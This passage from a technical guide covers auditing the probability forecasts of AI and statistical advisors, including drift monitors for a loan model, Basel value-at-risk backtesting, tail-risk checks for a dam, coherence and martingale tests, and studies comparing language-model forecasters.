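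- A change detector computed a range of plausible slopes from every possible starting month and raised an alarm when no single slope fitted all of the ranges.

Xu developed the method on the years 2004 to 2015 and kept January 2016 to August 2025 as a later test.

| Alarm in the later test | Model retrained every January | Model frozen in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Level outside tolerance | January 2018 | January 2018 |
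| Slope below 0.646 | none | none |
| Change in slope | August 2019, upward | April 2018, downward |

The level alarms are the clearest result. The evidence was above 20 in 69 of the 116 months for the retrained model and in 70 for the frozen one. Xu responds to such an alarm by correcting the overall level and leaving the ranking unchanged.

The slope alarms are harder to interpret. In simulations on the same monthly loans with a constant slope, the detector falsely signalled a change in 1.6% of runs for the frozen model and 4.1% for the retrained one, so the frozen model's alarm is stronger evidence of a change. The retrained model's alarm pointed upward, but its cumulative slope estimates, each based on all the data up to that month, averaged slightly lower from the alarm onward (0.927) than before it (0.954). In the development years, the same detector had signalled an upward change for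 the retrained model in January 2005, the month of its first retraining under monitoring, and in March 2005 it had signalled a downward change for a model frozen in 2003. Xu also reports choosing the never-reset slope test as the main one after seeing results from the mortgage data, so the lack of an alarm from that test is less persuasive than a prediction registered beforehand would be.

Xu also examined how much of the monthly movement in the AUROC reflects a real change. Xu kept each month's loans and number of prepayments but redrew at random which loans prepaid, with the slope fixed at 0.759. For the retrained model, this reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in the AUROC in the development years (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% in the later test (48% to 100%). A team that investigates every dip in the AUROC will therefore spend much of its time on chance and on changes in the mix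 of loans. These percentages depend on the assumed slope, and the method did not fit the frozen model in the later years, when the redrawn AUROC varied 2.7 times as much as the real one.

The slope test detects deterioration from a baseline, so a model can pass it without ever having been calibrated. The model's slope during its first three years was 0.759, which means its probabilities were already too extreme, and the alarm boundary was set relative to that figure. The test would also miss advisor B, which doubles every risk but has a slope of 0.99. The step that makes the test immune to shared shocks also prevents it from detecting errors shared by all loans.

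The method also needs many events. Xu skips the slope calculation in any month with fewer than five events, and the bank expects fewer than one default a month. In simulations of monthly prepayments with a true slope of 0.90, the test typically ruled out a slope of 1 after 2 months with 50,000 loans and after 26 months with 2,000.

### Catching a recent change

An e-process that runs from the first day is slow to detect when a calibrated advisor becomes miscalibrated. Suppose the advisor is calibrated for its first 5,000 loans and the true rate then jumps to 2%. By the time of the jump, the bet on 2% will have shrunk to about two ten-millionths. The auditor then needs roughly 4,750 more loans to reach 20, instead of 765.

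The remedy is to start a new bet every month and add up the stakes from all the bets. A bet placed just before the change has few earlier losses to recover. However, restarting weakens the guarantee. With an alarm level of 20 and monthly restarts, a calibrated advisor goes at least 20 months on average before a false alarm, but over a long enough run a false alarm may be almost certain. When Xu simulated 144 months with the slope exactly at its permitted limit, the restarted slope test reached 20 in 49% to 58% of runs. A bank that can accept one false alarm in ten years on average could set the level at 120.

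Control charts, the older tool, plot a measure each month and raise an alarm when it leaves a fixed band. A common variant, the CUSUM, keeps a running total of deviations in the unfavourable direction and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, so here too good years do not offset later bad ones. Xu compared several monitors on simulated books of 4,000 loans. The alarm levels were set so that each monitor would give a false alarm in about 5% of 144-month runs at the limit of tolerance. In one scenario the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. In two others the slope stayed the same while either the overall level rose or the scores became less spread out.

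| Monitor | Detected the fall in slope | Median delay | Alarms when only the level rose | Alarms when only the spread changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted slope test | 99% | 45 months | 0% | 0% |
| CUSUM of scores | 100% | 16 months | 81% | 74% |
| Control chart of the AUROC | 4% | 79 months | 5% | 17% |
| Restarted level monitor | 7% | 28 months | 100% | 3% |

The CUSUM raised an alarm almost three times as fast as the restarted slope test, although Xu had predicted the reverse. It was also far less specific, raising an alarm for nearly any change, including falls in the slope that were within tolerance. The AUROC chart was worse in both respects. With the industry's usual limits, it gave false alarms in almost every run, and after Xu widened the limits, it missed the fall in slope.

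These properties suit different decisions. The bank can use a CUSUM or a restarted test to decide when to investigate, because learning of a problem 29 months earlier justifies a false alarm that takes up an analyst's afternoon. Withdrawing the advisor has much larger consequences, so the bank should want evidence that a calibrated advisor would have at most a 5% chance of producing at any point in its life. The audit plan has to name the monitor that triggers each action, because an auditor who runs four monitors and acts on whichever crosses its threshold first reintroduces the problem of repeated testing.

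### Signals that need no outcomes

Changes in the inputs are visible on the day a borrower applies. Lenders often measure them with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each score band now, aᵢ, with the share when the developers built the model, bᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Suppose applicants used to be half farms and half shops, and farms now make up 70%. The index is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth checking and one above 0.25 is a major shift.

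The index doesn't measure calibration. If the advisor correctly gives farms 1.5% and shops 0.5%, the shift toward farms raises its average forecast from 1.0% to 1.2%, and defaults rise to match. A recession that doubles every borrower's risk, however, may leave the applications unchanged. In Xu's simulations, the spread of the scores rose and fell in cycles while the relation between scores and prepayments stayed fixed, and the PSI at its usual thresholds raised an alarm in every run.

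A high value is still a good reason to act early. The auditor can find out which kind of applicant has become more common, check how many such cases the earlier audits contained, and start a separate bet on that group before its outcomes arrive.

If the advisor is a language model, the auditor should also watch for unannounced version changes. The bank can submit the same 200 loan files, unchanged, every month and compare the probabilities. If the average moves from 1.0% to 1.4%, and repeated runs on the same day differ by much less than that, the model or its settings have changed, though only outcomes can show which average was closer to the truth. The auditor then closes the old record and starts a new stake at 1 for the new version.

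## Auditing advice on tail risks with almost no outcomes

A dam's owner asks an AI advisor how likely the dam is to fail in the coming year, and the advisor answers 0.5%. Most audit methods rely on counting events, but the dam has stood for 20 years without failing. The auditor has to use milder events, which are more common, and checks that need no outcomes.

### Twenty years without a disaster

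If the yearly risk is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. For 20 years:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 20 years without a disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

The record favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only 1.1. An auditor who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the lower figure a probability of about 53%. The dam would have to stand for almost 600 years before the record favoured the lower figure by a factor of 20, the alarm level for continuous monitoring. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 20 years without a failure rule out only yearly risks above about 14%.

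A failure would not settle whether the yearly risk is 0.5% or 1% either. The chance of at least one failure in 20 years is 9.5% at the lower figure and 18.2% at the higher, so seeing one would multiply the odds in favour of the higher figure by 1.9.

Pooling similar dams helps more than waiting. Fifty dams provide 1,000 dam-years in two decades, with five expected failures if the annual failure rate is 0.5% and ten if it is 1%. But one storm or design flaw can bring down several dams, so the effective sample may be much smaller.

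### Why daily value-at-risk is easier to check

Banks face a much easier version of the problem in their trading books. A model's daily value-at-risk at the 99% level is the loss it expects the bank to exceed on only 1% of days. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 2.5 breaches a year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2022, sorts the yearly count into three zones:

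- **Green, 0 to 4 breaches.** The count alone gives no reason to doubt the model.
- **Amber, 5 to 9 breaches.** The supervisor raises the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement from 1.50 to between 1.70 and 1.92.
- **Red, 10 or more breaches.** The multiplier rises to 2.00, or the supervisor forbids the bank to use the model.

The error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* give the chance of landing in each zone:

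| True share of days with a breach | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off works well. A cut-off of five breaches rejects an accurate model 10.8% of the time and accepts a model with twice the intended breach rate 43.9% of the time. Raising the cut-off to seven reduces false alarms to 1.4% but accepts the inaccurate model 76.4% of the time. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single cut-off. In the amber zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to present more information about its model before they act.

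Two of the counting rules would suit other advisors. A day when the model produces no figure counts as a breach, so a model cannot improve its record by failing to answer. Banks also count breaches twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions, and the larger count decides the zone. The second count accounts for traders changing their positions during the day, much as doctors change a patient's risk after a forecast.

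The zones still don't account for the size of breaches. A bank with three breaches is in the green zone whether each was €1,000 or the third wiped out its capital. Capital rules published by BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, use expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which the breach count does not test. The probabilities in the table also assume that days are independent, but turbulent days tend to come together, and a bank with four breaches in one week is still in the green zone. A model that greatly overstates risk will also never leave the green zone.

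The test works mainly because a one-in-100 day occurs two or three times a year. A loss that should occur once in 50 years has about a 2% chance of occurring during the test, whether or not the model's estimate of it is good.

### From moderate thresholds to extreme ones

An auditor who has checked an advisor at the 99% level can try to extend the result to rarer losses, but must assume how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. The Basel Committee made such an assumption when it set the multipliers. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the model's figure is the 98th percentile of losses rather than the 99th. If daily results follow a bell curve, multiplying that figure by about 1.13 gives the 99th percentile. The committee warned that the increase may have to be larger if the distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies.

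A common model of fat tails is the power law, in which

chance of a loss above k × t = k^(−a) × chance of a loss above t

A smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. Suppose a trading book loses more than €1 million on 2% of days. The loss that it exceeds on rarer days depends on the assumed curve:

| Assumed tail | Loss exceeded on 1% of days | On 0.1% of days | On 0.01% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
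| Bell curve | €1.13 million | €1.50 million | €1.81 million |
| Power law, a = 3 | €1.26 million | €2.71 million | €5.85 million |
| Power law, a = 2 | €1.41 million | €4.47 million | €14.1 million |

The estimates are within 25% of one another at the 1% level, but at the 0.01% level the highest is almost eight times the lowest. A year of data is barely enough to distinguish the curves where they are close, so the estimate at the extreme depends mostly on which curve the auditor chooses.

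Estimating the exponent from the data still leaves it very uncertain when there are few large losses. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. With 20 such losses and an estimate of 3, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.3. The chance that a loss above the threshold is more than ten times the threshold could then be from 2% down to 0.005%.

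The ECB's guide to internal models shows how soon the data run out. One method it accepts ranks n simulated results from the largest loss down and reads off the value at position

m = (n + 1) × (1 − level)

With 250 results and a level of 99%, m is 2.51, so the estimate lies about halfway between the second and third largest losses. At 99.9%, m is 0.251, so the estimate lies beyond the largest simulated loss. The ECB expects banks to assume that a loss worse than any simulated one is possible, but the ranked results contain no information about its size.

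For the dam, the auditor could compare the advisor's flood probabilities with river records at 3, 4 and 5 metres. If the observed-to-expected ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.8, the advisor increasingly understates risk as floods get larger, and its figure for 8 metres deserves no trust without other support. A steady ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the same process produces moderate and extreme events. That assumption can fail abruptly. An earth dam, for example, may be undamaged until water flows over the top, which can wash it away. Even without such a break, calibration can be good at moderate levels and poor in the tail, as it was for heavy rain.

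### When more capable models give worse distributions

A language model that forecasts better than another at a moderate threshold can forecast worse at a more extreme one. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. Each model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for a future value. The researchers scored these with the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

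They then ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks, and calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

Their main benchmark uses a simulated world, so no model can have read the outcomes. Computer players compete in FreeCiv, an open-source game about building empires. The researchers freeze each game partway through, turn it into a written report of about 350 lines, and ask the models to forecast values such as a civilisation's treasury, population or number of cities. The more capable models did better at the nearest of seven horizons but worse at the farthest.

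A simpler experiment tested the cause. Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention made cases fall. The models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In a control, the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop. The more capable models did worse on the epidemics and better on the control, so a crash alone does not explain the reversal. (One appendix describes the control as showing no correlation, but every figure given for it is positive.)

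The real data included:

- weekly measles counts for 1,339 combinations of state and season in the United States from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine
- COVID-19 cases in 60 countries
- house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, with the history ending in December 2005
- consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation.

| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with accuracy | 95% interval |
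|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | nearest | +0.67 | |
| Simulated world | farthest | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line control | up to 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Measles | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19 | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
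| Hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

Influenza did not show the reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on modern US surveillance data and +0.22 on historical epidemics, and neither differed significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the problem only where growth accelerates sharply, and influenza rises less steeply than measles. But the historical comparison covered only seven models, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

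**By the Brier score, however, more capable models did better.** On yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.45. Question wording did not explain the difference from CRPS. For the four kinds of quantity that often declined, the researchers used the models' percentile forecasts to calculate the probability of exceeding a middling value, then computed the Brier score. The correlation was +0.50 by that score and −0.51 by the CRPS of the same forecasts.

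A small example shows how this can happen. Two advisors forecast next month's cases, and the hospital cares about a threshold of 1,000. Both give an 85% chance of exactly 800 cases. One puts the other 15% on 1,500 cases and the other puts it on a million. The month brings 800 cases. Both gave a 15% chance of exceeding 1,000, so both have a Brier score of 0.0225. Their CRPS values are

0.0225 × (1,500 − 800) = 15.75

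0.0225 × (1,000,000 − 800) ≈ 22,500

The more capable models made this kind of error. Their 90th percentiles followed the growth upward, while their 10th percentiles hardly moved.

The more capable models' 90th percentiles were still better calibrated than those of the other models. All the models tended to set this percentile too low. If it were right, 90% of outcomes would fall below it, but only 61% did at the farthest horizon in the simulated world, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. The more capable models lost on the CRPS because their overshoots were enormous. A hospital that opens a ward when cases pass 1,000 might still prefer these models, but a hospital that orders supplies in proportion to the forecast should not.

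Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the whole distribution or calculating the Brier score at several high thresholds. Their own measles results cast doubt on the second option. At 16 weeks, the Brier score favoured more capable models at every threshold from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Those models' forecasts were worse above that range, where an auditor would think to look only after seeing the forecasts. A score that gives extra weight to high values would include that region if its weight has no upper limit.

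**Telling the models what the numbers represented helped on some datasets but not others.** Giving them the country and starting date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, though some of that gain may be leakage. Naming the data also turned the correlation positive for house prices and weakened the reversal for measles and the simulated epidemics. It made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about these episodes. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

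A separate experiment compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the models forecast epidemics 210 days ahead, post-training made the error at least ten times larger for 41% of the series with the smaller model and 63% with the larger one. It had this effect on none of the straight-line series. This experiment is better evidence about causes than a comparison across companies, whose models differ in many ways at once. But the models continued a list of numbers instead of stating percentiles, so the experiment does not show that post-training has the same effect on an advisor that answers questions.

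Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth was known to have broken, and this selection is a form of the forecaster's dilemma. The measles and simulated-world data avoid this bias, but their intervals barely exclude zero, and the measles correlation at 16 weeks shrinks to −0.20 without the three Mistral models. However, keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened the result in both data sets.

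The forecasts also stopped at the 90th percentile, so the study cannot show how well any model estimates a one-in-1,000 risk. And it cannot show how often deployed advisors make this error or whether later models still do. But it gives an auditor good reason not to choose an advisor for long-range tail risks by its general benchmark scores or its Brier score at one threshold.

### Coherence between related probabilities

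The auditor can find some errors before any outcomes are known. Probabilities for related events have to obey the laws of probability, so if an advisor's estimates break those laws, at least one estimate must be wrong.

| Questions about the dam | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Will it fail this year? Will it get through the year without failing? | The two probabilities add up to 100% |
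| Will it fail within one year? Within ten? | The ten-year risk is at least as high |
| Will the water rise above 5 metres? Above 6? | The risk for 6 metres is no higher |
| Will it fail during a flood? For any reason? | The risk during a flood is no higher |

The most useful check for a rare disaster breaks it into steps:

yearly risk = P(flood) × P(failure if flood) + P(no flood) × P(failure if no flood)

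Suppose the advisor gives a 2% chance of a major flood, a 20% chance of failure in such a flood and a 0.1% chance of failure otherwise. The overall chance of failure is then 0.4% + 0.098%, or about 0.5%, which matches the advisor's direct estimate. If its direct estimate had been 0.1%, at least one of the four numbers would have to be wrong, because floods alone contribute 0.4%. The breakdown also lets the auditor check the chance of a flood against records from many rivers, separately from the chances of failure, for which there is almost no data.

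The auditor should ask each question in a new session, because an advisor that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them by subtraction. Averaging several runs also makes sense, since random variation between runs produces small contradictions.

*Consistency* also needs a scale, because a gap of one percentage point matters more at 1% than at 50%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market and measures the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If an advisor prices the same event at a in one answer and at b in another, this definition gives

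guaranteed profit = −2 × ln( √(a × b) + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)) )

The forecaster fails if the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more. That cut-off corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election. The measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, but the cut-off is still too lenient for the bank. Suppose an advisor gives a loan a 1% chance of default and a 97% chance of no default, which implies a 3% chance of default. The guaranteed profit is 0.005, so the advisor passes, even though its two answers fall on opposite sides of the bank's 2% threshold for a review. An auditor of rare risks should base the cut-off on the decision that the advice informs.

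A coherence failure proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but not which one. Passing proves much less, because an advisor's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If the dam's true risk is 5%, an advisor can estimate it at 0.5% and give related answers that are perfectly consistent with that estimate.

### Revisions that nobody can predict

An advisor often forecasts the same event repeatedly as news arrives. If it uses all the information behind its earlier forecasts, nobody should be able to predict from those forecasts whether the next one will be higher or lower on average. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale:

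average of the next forecast, given the forecasts so far = current forecast

A common violation is updating too slowly on new evidence. Suppose the evidence justifies raising a risk estimate from 2% to 4%, but the advisor closes only half the remaining gap each month. Its estimates are 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%. After the first rise, anyone who knows this pattern can predict the next.

Rare events set a trap here. Take a 1% risk of default spread evenly over a year. After a month without a default, the right forecast for the rest of the year is about 0.92%, and it keeps falling each month. This looks predictable, but there was also a 0.083% chance that the borrower would default in the first month and the forecast would jump to 100%. The average is

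0.083% × 100% + 99.917% × 0.917% = 1%

so the sequence is a martingale. In a record without defaults, nearly every revision should be slightly downward. An auditor who counts rises and falls would wrongly reject a correct advisor, and one who averages the revisions needs some defaults in the record to balance the declines.

Forecasts of an amount, such as the height of next spring's flood, move in both directions and avoid this trap. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, developed a test that uses the whole forecast distribution:

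1. Take two consecutive forecasts of the same flood, say from January and February.
2. Draw a random height from the February forecast, as if it were the outcome. Suppose it is 5.4 metres.
3. Find the probability that the January forecast gave to a lower height. If it was 70%, record 0.70.
4. Repeat for every consecutive pair. For the last forecast, use the real height once it is known, or leave this step out.
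5. Check whether the recorded values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of one another, with a standard test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

The random draws replace outcomes that the auditor does not have. Older methods checked only whether revisions to a single best guess averaged zero and were uncorrelated. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a forecaster whose error those methods miss. The forecaster predicts the sum of a series of random shocks and always has the right central estimate, but believes the shocks are twice as large as they are. Revisions to the central estimate pass the older tests, but the recorded values bunch around 0.5 because each new forecast differs from the last by less than the forecaster said to expect. The bunching is strongest near the end of the sequence and faint when many shocks are still to come, so the error in a long-range forecast shows only after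 many revisions.

Failing a test that leaves out the real outcome is serious because, allowing for the test's usual false-alarm rate, it means the sequence of forecasts is not calibrated for any outcome. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should rule out an unannounced version change.

Passing this test is weak evidence of accuracy. Wilkinson and Ferro note that a good sequence of forecasts about one event would probably also pass as a sequence about an unrelated event, because only the last value would change. An advisor that says 0.5% every month regardless of the news also makes no predictable revisions. Wilkinson and Ferro also construct three forecasts in which each neighbouring pair passes but the pair formed by the first and last fails, so it is worth also testing pairs that are further apart. All their examples are mathematical. We don't yet know how well the test works on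 real forecasts or how many revisions it needs.

### Comparing independent advisors

Another check is to put the same question to several advisors. If one puts the dam's yearly risk at 0.5% and another at 5%, then whatever the true risk is, one of them is off by a factor of at least √10 (about 3.2), though the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) provides some evidence on what counts as an independent advisor. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates with reasons, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz used language models for all these roles and assigned each expert a persona, such as a malware engineer or a former intelligence analyst.

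On ten questions about ransomware, they compared the effect of changing the persona with the effect of changing the model, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

| What differs | Average gap in the first round | Gap after mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Model, same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Five personas of one model are therefore a poor substitute for five advisors. Their answers start out fairly similar and become almost identical once they see a summary of one another's views. An auditor who used the final spread to measure uncertainty would be far too confident. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round answers and at the differences between models.

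Advisors sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. For ransom payments, both models gave much lower figures than human experts. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts had started by multiplying the two instead of using the average payment alone. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Similarly, one of a bank's advisors might read "default" as a missed payment and another as bankruptcy.

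Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because models that learned from similar texts can share the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 survey of experts on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts gave 120. The models' agreement doesn't show whether they or the experts are right. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Expert panels can also disagree, so they are not a fixed standard. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two panels of experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same questions, and GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one of them.

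### Proxy tasks with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz wanted estimates of quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that an attacker with a certain AI model succeeds. They argue that an advisor should first pass tests on similar quantities whose values are known, and that failure should disqualify it.

Their proxies were the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time, showed a panel of five personas the other results and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing rate. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for the two leading models.

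| Measure | GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the true rates | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Average error | 4.5 to 6.1 points |
| Expected calibration error | 1.6 to 4.1 points |

Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points, so the panels clearly improved on this baseline. The calibration error is the smaller of the two partly because errors cancel within bins.

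The researchers also checked whether the estimates depended on relevant evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names. This shows that the models were not just interpolating between numbers, but they may have remembered results from their training data. Two of the benchmarks appeared after both models' training data ended, but an early version of the third appeared before.

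These results do not carry over easily to rare disasters. A calibration error of 1.6 points is small for a success rate of 40%, but for the dam it would be more than three times the stated risk. The panels' stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the calibration gap was largest where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. Estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster requires the same kind of extrapolation beyond known cases.

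A proxy is more convincing when its probabilities are as small as the one in question. The dam's auditor could ask the advisor for the yearly chance that individual spillway gates jam at dams across the country. With 10,000 gate-years at an average stated risk of 0.5%, the auditor should expect 50 jammed gates. If the true risk were one and a half times as high and gates failed independently, a sample this size would reveal the error more than 90% of the time. Failing this test would show that the advisor cannot be trusted with small probabilities for dam equipment, but passing would show only that it can estimate how often gates jam, and dams can fail in other ways.

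## Deciding what the evidence warrants and who acts on it

An auditor who counts 13 defaults where the advisor forecast 10 still has to tell the bank what to do. The auditor can conclude that the advisor is miscalibrated, that it is calibrated within the tolerance, or that the data are insufficient to decide. What the bank should do depends on that conclusion and on the consequences of an error.

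### Three verdicts

For borrowers with a stated default risk of 1%, the bank's decision rule compares the 95% interval for the default rate with the 2% threshold. If the interval includes 2%, the data are inconclusive. Testing whether the rate differs from 1% is a separate check, and the two can lead to different conclusions.

| Defaults | 95% interval | Significantly different from 1%? | Verdict against the 2% limit |
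|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 0.2% to 7.0% | no | the data could not tell |
| 13 of 1,000 | 0.7% to 2.2% | no | the data could not tell |
| 130 of 10,000 | 1.1% to 1.5% | yes | calibrated within the tolerance |
| 40 of 1,000 | 2.9% to 5.4% | yes | miscalibration found |

With 130 defaults in 10,000 loans, the advisor clearly understates risk, but the bank is still right to skip the review. Capital calculations have a tighter error tolerance, so auditors should state which use each verdict covers.

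The bank still has to act when the data are inconclusive. With a Jeffreys prior, 13 defaults in 1,000 loans give a posterior mean default rate of 1.35% and about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 2%. Skipping the review therefore costs about €67 per loan in expected losses, while the review costs €100, so the bank should keep skipping it and collect more outcomes. If the next 1,000 loans also produce 13 defaults, the upper end of the interval will be about 1.9%, which would settle that the default rate is below the 2% at which the two options cost the same.

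That reasoning suits small loans, where the bank can absorb a mistake and change course next year, but it is less suited to a hospital deciding which patients to send home.

| Verdict | Errors are cheap and reversible | Errors are costly or irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration found | Correct the probabilities and keep using the advisor | Stop using it for the affected cases until a corrected version passes on new ones |
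| Calibrated within the tolerance | Keep it, and repeat the audit when the next window closes | Keep it, but check small groups and severe outcomes separately |
| The data could not tell | Act on the best estimate and keep collecting outcomes | Add a safety margin or let people decide, and set a date for the next verdict |

### Choosing a response

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, lists several ways a bank can respond to a model that performs badly. The bank can adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model, or add an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. The guidance also suggests limiting a model's use when a bank has to start using it before validation is complete.

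**Shifting the intercept** corrects the overall level of predicted risk without changing the ranking. Advisor B doubled every risk, so lowering all its log-odds by about 0.7 turns its forecasts of 0.4% and 3.6% into the true risks, 0.2% and 1.8%.

Refitting the slope as well as the intercept can correct probabilities that are too extreme or too moderate, but it needs many more events than shifting the intercept alone. One of advisor B's ten events came from the lower-risk group and nine from the higher-risk group. If the split had by chance been three and seven, the estimated slope would have fallen from 0.99 to 0.38. Refitting would then have changed the forecasts to 0.6% and 1.4%, and the lower-risk group's forecast would have been three times its true risk. Shifting only the intercept would still have given about 0.2% and 1.8%, because it uses only the total number of events.

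**A safety margin** makes sense when understating risk is much worse than overstating it. European rules require one in capital calculations, where the ECB expects a bank's margin of conservatism to reflect the likely range of estimation errors. For everyday decisions, a margin can be expensive. If the bank used the top of its interval, 2.2%, it would spend €100,000 reviewing all 1,000 loans. If the true rate were 1.3%, those reviews would save only €65,000.

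Restricting use works when the errors are confined to one group or lie close to a threshold. The bank could keep the advisor for shop loans and send farm loans to an officer. Withdrawing the advisor helps only if its replacement is better, and the officers' own estimates may never have been audited.

### Recalibrating on a handful of events

Recalibration can make a good advisor worse. Suppose the bank replaces a forecast of 1% with the default rate it observes. The next table assumes independent defaults and compares the error from keeping the forecast with the typical (root-mean-square) error from replacing it, in percentage points.

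| True rate | Error if the bank keeps 1% | Typical error after correcting on 1,000 loans | After correcting on 10,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1.3% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 1.5% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 2.0% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

With 1,000 loans, the correction helps on average only if the true rate is above about 1.4% or below about 0.7%. An advisor that understates risk by a quarter is better left uncorrected until more outcomes are known.

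Correcting only after an alarm avoids many needless changes, but the corrections that are made tend to overshoot. If the true rate is 1.5% and the bank corrects only after 16 or more defaults, the count averages about 18.5 when a correction is made, so the new forecast averages about 1.85%. After a false alarm on a calibrated advisor, the new forecast averages about 1.7%.

A partial correction reduces both problems. The bank multiplies the stated risk by

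(observed events + k) / (expected events + k)

where k sets how much the bank trusts the advisor, measured in events. With k = 10, a year with 16 defaults instead of 10 gives 26/20, so 1% becomes 1.3% instead of 1.6%. A single bank has little evidence for choosing k, although records from other banks can supply it.

More events help little if they all come from good years. In the ten-year loan record, the first five years had 32 defaults among 5,000 loans. A bank that recalibrated at that point would have cut its forecast from 1% to 0.64%, just before a year with 30 defaults in 1,000 loans.

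Any correction the bank chooses creates a new version of the advisor. The auditor needs new outcomes to test that version, and the first 12-month outcomes are a year away.

Some models recalibrate themselves as data arrive. Under the ECB's June 2026 guide, banks that use such models to calculate capital should justify the design, prevent the model from making material changes automatically, and check whether a series of small updates adds up to a material change. Automatic recalibration is risky when events are rare. If about 83 loans complete their window each month and a 1% default forecast is calibrated, 43% of months will have no defaults. An advisor that reset its forecast to the latest month's rate would forecast zero after each of those months.

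### Grading errors by their consequences

An observed-to-expected ratio of 1.3 does not tell a bank's managers how much an error matters. In its 2019 reporting instructions, the ECB has each bank's validation staff translate their findings into four levels:

1. Adequate, with no deficiencies and no need for follow-up.
2. Adequate, with minor deficiencies that do not significantly bias the risk estimates.
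3. Major deficiencies, such as an error that could change risk-weighted exposure by at least 5% but less than 10%.
4. Severe deficiencies, such as an error that could change it by 10% or more.

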